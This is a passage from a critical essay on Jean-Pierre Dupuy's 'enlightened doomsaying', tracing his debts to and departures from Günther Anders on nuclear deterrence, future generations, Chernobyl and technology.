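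Elsewhere in the same article, Dupuy weakens his own case. He thinks the most likely response to climate change is adaptation, citing Easter Island as an example. According to the archaeologists he follows, rats destroyed the island's forest, and the inhabitants lost their boats and deep-sea fishing but survived, partly by eating the rats. Dupuy describes this as a decline with no endpoint. If he is right that such a future is the most likely, there is no final event to hold fixed, and Gillouard's objection stands for the case that matters most.

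### Who would be moved to act

The psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel, who found Jonas naive, finds Dupuy too sophisticated to be convincing. According to Gillouard, Castel thinks that readers who are told the catastrophe is both inevitable and avoidable will end up wondering how inevitable it really is. He prefers to assert outright that less time separates him from the last human being than from Christopher Columbus. Gillouard worries that this certainty could lead people to resign themselves or to scramble for whatever comforts remain.

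Dupuy admits that his ideas are difficult, and in 2020 he suggests that the audience need not understand them. A prophet can present the future as fate while secretly allowing for how listeners will react, and this works better if they don't know what he is doing. But Dupuy calls this a ruse, and it doesn't help in the more democratic version that his own proposal is based on, where a group knowingly adopts a fixed future. Firms can profit from following a growth plan even when they know how it works, but people who know that they put the accident in their forecast to frighten themselves have less reason to be frightened.

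Shores raises a more political doubt about whether people will coordinate around a shared image of the future, as Dupuy's account requires. Those who profit from fossil fuels may prefer their short-term gains, and some may expect to shelter from the consequences. Shores cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men consulted about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and the group spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed. These men believed in the catastrophe and planned their escape, which is a problem for Dupuy's view that disbelief is the main obstacle.

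Shores adds that people who see such powerful opponents may feel helpless, and that thinking the outcome is still undecided could move them to act. Dupuy has said that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action". That is a reasonable limit for a philosopher, but French planners had to bring the parties together and could offer them growth. Dupuy does not explain who would bring the parties together around a disaster, or what they would gain.

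Dupuy's closest thing to evidence about behaviour is a conjecture in the 2022 article, based on the investor Peter Thiel's account of financial bubbles. If a share will be worth $100 provided global capitalism survives, and an investor privately gives that a 10 per cent chance, the share's expected value is $10. On Thiel's account, investors find the other scenario too horrible to consider, so they count only the scenarios in which they survive and pay close to $100. Dupuy concludes that an unexamined fear of catastrophe drove their optimism, and that this justifies a more rational catastrophism. If Thiel is right, people can fix on a single future and act on it. But these investors fixed on the future they hoped for because they could not bear to think about catastrophe, which is what Dupuy asks people to keep doing.

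## What Dupuy takes from Anders and where he departs from him

Dupuy came to Anders later than to Jonas. In his 2004 preface on nanotechnology, he presents his work as a continuation of Jonas's and does not mention Anders. Anders's main book had no French translation until 2002, as the French writer Renaud Garcia notes in *Günther Anders*, his 2021 portrait in À contretemps. The change seems to have come around 2005, when Dupuy wrote the paper "Mourning the Future". He later showed a Stanford class slides also titled "Mourning the Future", which centre on a story by Anders and are reproduced in *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy* (Dupuy and Chou, 2009).

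Anders's *Hiroshima est partout* (Seuil, 2008) has a preface by Dupuy, apparently the only one he has written for a book by Anders. The book collects a diary Anders kept in Japan in 1958, a 1964 speech on the dead of "three world wars", and his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew the weather plane that gave the signal for the bombing of Hiroshima. In a 1982 introduction, Anders assigned these texts to the prehistory of the anti-nuclear movement. According to the library catalogue's summary, the speech anticipates what Jonas later wrote about the ethical role of fear, and Dupuy argues in the preface that the texts are still powerfully relevant.

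### Noah in mourning

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy retells Anders's version of the biblical flood. Noah is tired of announcing a disaster that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man who has lost a child or a wife may do. A curious crowd asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. They laugh and ask when this happened. He says it happened tomorrow. The day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. He goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false." Later a roofer joins them because it is already raining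 over the mountains.

Anders published the story in *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (1972). Dupuy quotes it from Thierry Simonelli's 2004 book on Anders and notes that Simonelli's French keeps very close to the German, which matters because Dupuy's reading depends on the tenses. Noah talks about tomorrow's flood as people talk about the past, and Dupuy concludes that the future in the story is as fixed as the past. He also finds the loop of projected time in the story, because Noah places himself after the flood, looks back, and brings the grief into the present, where it moves two craftsmen to start work.

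The carpenter is a problem for this reading because he wants to make the prophecy false, and nobody can do that if the future is fixed. Dupuy quotes the carpenter's line to illustrate this difficulty. He answers that ordinary people already live with the contradiction. When a tragedy strikes a family, its members feel that it was bound to happen, although they did not think it inevitable beforehand.

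If Noah and his helpers finish the ark in time, the flood will still come, and only his claim that nobody will survive to mourn will turn out false. Read this way, the story is about people who can prevent deaths but not the disaster itself. That is close to the view of Servigne and Stevens, the collapse theorists whom Dupuy criticises.

A vivid warning seems enough to account for everything in the plot. The townspeople have heard the forecast for years, but now a man appears dressed for a funeral, intending to exploit their curiosity, spite and superstition. He makes them feel deaths they had only heard about, which is what Anders hoped his exercises for the imagination would do.

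Someone in the Stanford class made a similar objection, asking whether the device was psychological rather than metaphysical. According to the notes that Dupuy and Chou include, Dupuy did not want to reduce it to a mood or a mental faculty. He replied that our institutions already contain a metaphysics of time, since we learn the result of an election from opinion polls before we vote. People do guide their actions by the future that a poll announces. But voters know that a poll can be wrong, and some of them vote in order to make it wrong, so the example fits a warning at least as well as a fixed future.

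### From future generations to humanity

Dupuy also uses the story to change the usual question about what the living owe to later generations. He thinks that question is unproductive, and his main example is the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls based justice on a contract, which requires that each side can do something for the other. Later generations inherit from earlier ones but can give them nothing back. Rawls also gave priority to the worst off. If every generation is better off than the one before, the first is the worst off, yet it has to make sacrifices for the rest. Kant had already found it puzzling that history might resemble building a house that only the last generation gets to live in.

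Dupuy adds that we cannot take a real personal interest in people who exist only as a possibility. He cites an astronomers' joke in which a man asks a lecturer how long the earth has before the sun burns it up, and is relieved that the answer is six billion years because he thought he had heard six million.

Dupuy's alternative is a duty concerning the fate of humanity, and so "in relation to ourselves, here and now". He derives this from Noah's remark that after the flood, everything that exists will never have existed. He argues that if humanity ended, all of history would lose its meaning, including what is already past, because later events give earlier ones their meaning. In class he illustrated this with the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, who supposedly answered, when asked about the impact of the French Revolution, that it was too early to tell. We therefore need humanity to have a future,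 regardless of whether future generations need us.

Taken literally, Noah's remark is false. If everyone died tomorrow, it would still be true that Mozart wrote operas. But a weaker claim is plausible: much of what people do has a point only if others come after them. If no one did, someone who plants an avenue of oaks, or starts work on a vaccine that will take forty years, would be wasting their time. This gives the living a reason to care about humanity's survival even if they don't love strangers. However, the argument applies only to the end of humanity or something close to it. Buried nuclear waste that kills ten thousand people in the year 5000 will not make anyone's life today less meaningful, so Dupuy's argument gives us no reason to prevent those deaths.

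Jonas's first duty already concerned the survival of humanity and did not rest on the claims of particular future people. Dupuy adds an appeal to the meaning of our own lives. Jonas, however, wanted a reason that would also bind a generation that didn't care what became of its work.

Anders asked people to greet the unborn as neighbours, so Dupuy departs from him here too. But Dupuy's point about lost meaning could supply an explanation that Anders left out. In *La condition atomique*, a review of *Hiroshima est partout*, Grandjean regrets that Anders never explains why humanity's survival is an absolute value. Anders omitted this deliberately, arguing that nobody about to jump in after a drowning man stops to debate why he should be saved. Grandjean doubts that this excuse still works in a book that reached French readers 63 years into the emergency.

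### The respite

Anders dated his Japanese diary to year 13 of the disaster. He thought the last age of history began on 6 August 1945, however the struggle against the bomb turned out, because even if people dismantle the weapons, they cannot unlearn how to make them. He called this *die Frist*, the respite. Arantes (2026), in *O discurso filosófico da Era Atômica*, describes it as a period that is very near its end and also endless. People can keep extending it but will never reach a day when the danger is over.

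In *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, Dupuy (2020) gives the idea a stronger sense. He holds that nuclear apocalypse will necessarily happen, but that its date is indeterminate and we can delay it. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (introduction dated January 2023), he says that we may be able to postpone it for ever. He argues again that a merely possible war would not motivate us enough to delay it.

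Anders's premise about knowledge supports only the claim that nuclear war will always remain possible. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent over a century and more than 99.9 per cent over a thousand years. But if people halved the annual chance every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance would never rise above about 2 per cent, even though they would still know how to build the bomb.

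Dupuy's slides argue from the possibility of nuclear war to its necessity without using probabilities, which he wants to avoid here. In projected time, whatever never happens was never possible, so a nuclear war, being possible, will happen. But if we postponed the war forever, it would never happen, and by the same rule it would always have been impossible. To avoid this conclusion, Dupuy has to rely on the indeterminacy of the future.

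Leaving out the date also protects the prophecy from refutation. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that without drastic disarmament, thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty". By 1970 he was clearly wrong. Dupuy comments that Snow should have written "necessity" rather than "certainty", but the more important difference is that Dupuy sets no deadline, so continued peace can't count against the prophecy, however long it lasts.

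### Deterrence and near misses

Dupuy says that Anders wrote little about nuclear deterrence but provides what we need to understand it. A familiar problem with deterrence is that the threat is hard to believe, since a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing from suicidal retaliation. Dupuy finds a solution in the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1973 that nobody has to threaten anything, because the weapons' "being there is quite enough." On this view, leaders hold back because they fear a crisis could get out of hand. Brodie added that if everyone were sure deterrence would always work against nuclear attack, it would lose most of its power to prevent other wars.

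This makes near misses useful to deterrence. In class Dupuy quoted Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, as counting 32. Each was a failure of safety, but it also reminded leaders that the accident was still possible and so sustained the fear that restrains them. In Dupuy's terms, the near misses are the historical evidence for ε, the small accident that must remain in the future for deterrence to work.

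Dupuy also considers a simpler explanation, that we have just been lucky. He says it is reasonable to expect the coin to come up tails one day, not least because it should have done so long ago. That reason is the gambler's fallacy, because earlier throws of a fair coin don't affect later ones, and a long run of heads is a reason to suspect that the coin is weighted. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is compatible with luck, with good safeguards and with useful fear, and Dupuy says that for lack of evidence we have to reason about the question a priori.

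Dupuy's practical rule is more worrying. He writes that in the nuclear age, people must treat every alert as though it were true, because assuming the worst is how they prevent it. That may be good advice for a diplomat, but a general staff that follows it by launching missiles in response to an alert could cause the catastrophe it fears. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov may have prevented a war by judging that a warning of American missiles was false. Dupuy himself reports that Russia has chosen to treat any missile approaching its territory as evidence of a nuclear attack, and that its doctrine allows it to launch before the missile lands.

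Anders rejected deterrence altogether. Grandjean explains that Anders denied atomic bombs are weapons, because a weapon is a means to an end and these bombs would destroy every end. He thought they could not even serve as threats, since a threat makes no sense if carrying it out would be absurd. He called on everyone whose work the bomb depends on to strike, and he wanted states to give up sovereignty over actions that harm other states. Muller (2016), in *Un code moral à l'âge atomique*, quotes his insistence that people in the atomic age must ask what morality demands, just as in any other age.

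Dupuy ends up close to this position. He calls the mere possession of nuclear weapons "a moral abomination". He also doubts that deterrence kept the peace, because states have seldom practised it in its pure form, which would require them to give up defending themselves against missiles. Still, his account provides an answer to Anders's argument about absurd threats, since Brodie's kind of deterrence needs no threat. But if the presence of the bombs makes leaders careful, that is a reason to keep the bombs, and Anders never offers his readers such a reason.

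### A failure of imagination or of metaphysics

Anders and Dupuy disagree most about why people do nothing. Anders thinks imagination and feeling cannot keep up with what people produce. In the 1982 introduction, which Aphelis quotes, he says that this gap makes a repetition of Hiroshima not only possible but probable. He therefore prescribes exercises for the imagination. Dupuy accepts that people fail to take in what they know, but he thinks a mistaken concept is the main cause. In his slides, he says the "major stumbling block" is that we conceive of the future as unreal, so he prescribes a theory of time instead.

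One of Dupuy's own examples favours Anders. He cites Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz, on why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform there. Levi quoted an old German saying that morally impossible things cannot exist. The killing these people refused to believe in was already going on around them. Anders's own difficulty was also with something that had already happened, the bombing of Hiroshima. If people cannot take in catastrophes that are undeniably real, making a future catastrophe seem as real as a past one will not help them take it in.

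Dupuy could reply that people can act on a belief without fully grasping it. A town that has been flooded will usually build a dyke, even if nobody there can imagine all the suffering the flood caused. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the town needed a new theory of time, because the flood itself convinced people. Dupuy needs something that will convince people before a catastrophe happens.

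### Murderers without malice

Dupuy stays closer to Anders when he writes about evil. The title of *悪意なき殺人者と憎悪なき被害者の住む楽園* (2011), a lecture Dupuy gave in Tokyo three months after the Fukushima accident, comes from a line in Anders's Japanese diary. The English version is *A Paradise Inhabited by Murderers Deprived of Wickedness* (2021), whose full title also mentions victims deprived of hatred. Anders could not understand why survivors of Hiroshima never spoke of the people who had dropped the bomb. They talked about the bombing as if it had been an earthquake or a tsunami. Dupuy takes from Anders the idea that human power to act has outgrown the human condition, so people can do enormous harm without wishing anyone ill.

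Dupuy's main case is Chernobyl. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, estimated that the accident would eventually kill 4,000 people. Dupuy points out that this figure covers only about 600,000 of those exposed. Radiation experts assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. If they applied this assumption to the millions of people who received lower doses, the total would be in the tens of thousands. For example, if five million people each had an extra one-in-five-hundred chance of a fatal cancer, about ten thousand of them would die, but no doctor could say which ones. Dupuy thinks officials treat these deaths as non-existent because nobody can identify the victims.

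Dupuy is willing to bet that the experts are competent and honest, and he thinks this makes the situation more serious. The harm comes from a way of working in which ethical questions are always somebody else's business. He says that French opponents of nuclear power threatened to kill him for this view.

Anders responded to the same accident by blaming the people in charge. In an interview with the German magazine *Natur*, which À contretemps quotes, he said that the public had to intimidate its rulers and threaten them in return. He later wrote that we may, and perhaps must, kill those who are prepared to kill humanity.

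Garcia complains that "enlightened catastrophists" have discovered Anders's merits now that everything is collapsing, and that they are softening his critique. He doesn't name Dupuy, but the phrase is Dupuy's. As Garcia presents him, Anders also wrote about television, slot machines and factory work, and wanted people to learn to hate a world of machines that makes them superfluous. Arantes reports a related charge from the French writers René Riesel and Jaime Semprun, who argue that catastrophism helps the authorities manage disasters and keep the public obedient.

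Garcia has a point about what Dupuy leaves out, and Eatherly's case shows why it matters. After the war Eatherly committed minor crimes to be punished, because nobody would hold him guilty for Hiroshima. Anders saw him as the opposite of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann excused himself by saying he had only been a cog in the machine, while Eatherly blamed himself for having been one. Dupuy writes that in a nuclear crisis, leaders "look more like marionettes", moved by forces they no longer control. If that is right, it is hard to see how any of them could take responsibility as Eatherly did.

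In his defence, Dupuy did not invent a milder Anders, since the Noah story and the murderers without malice are both in Anders's own writings. Anders's late call for violence is not obviously the part worth saving. Garcia concedes that readers who protested at the time had good reasons, because hotheads eager to be heroes might take a moralist at his word. Riesel and Semprun's charge also fits Dupuy badly, because he objected to the precautionary principle for turning disaster into one more cost to manage.

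### Newer technologies

Anders used the term Promethean shame for the shame people feel at having been born, with all their flaws, instead of manufactured like a machine. The concept seems well suited to newer technologies. Garcia sees it in transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits by merging with machines. In 2004 Dupuy discussed similar ideas, without using the term, when he wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, and its convergence with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. In his account, the researchers first redefine nature, life and the mind as machines, then try to reproduce and redesign them, starting with artificial intelligence and artificial life.

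Dupuy thinks this will leave people with far more to decide and no basis for deciding. If they take over from nature, they will have to choose what to make and why. He asks in whose name they will exercise this power once they see themselves as machines. He complains that critics prefer to talk about runaway nanomachines eating the biosphere, a danger that anyone can dismiss by denying that such machines are possible.

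This argument is closer to Jonas, who feared for the image of the human being, than to Anders. Anders's Promethean shame is the feeling of being inferior to the things we have made. Dupuy is worried about confident people whose technology works, because each success will make their mechanical picture of life harder to question, even if it is false.

Anders's influence is easier to see in the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, although Dupuy does not name him there. Dupuy writes that an atomic weapon is not neutral, and that its users' intentions do not determine whether it does good or evil. He compares it to firearms, whose owners seem to him to give up their free will. The same introduction lists synthetic biology and human genome editing among the technologies that may escape their inventors' control, and says that nuclear war gave him the template for his doomsaying. That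 template suits an engineered virus that leaks from a laboratory better than it suits genome editing that goes to plan, which was the kind of change Jonas feared.
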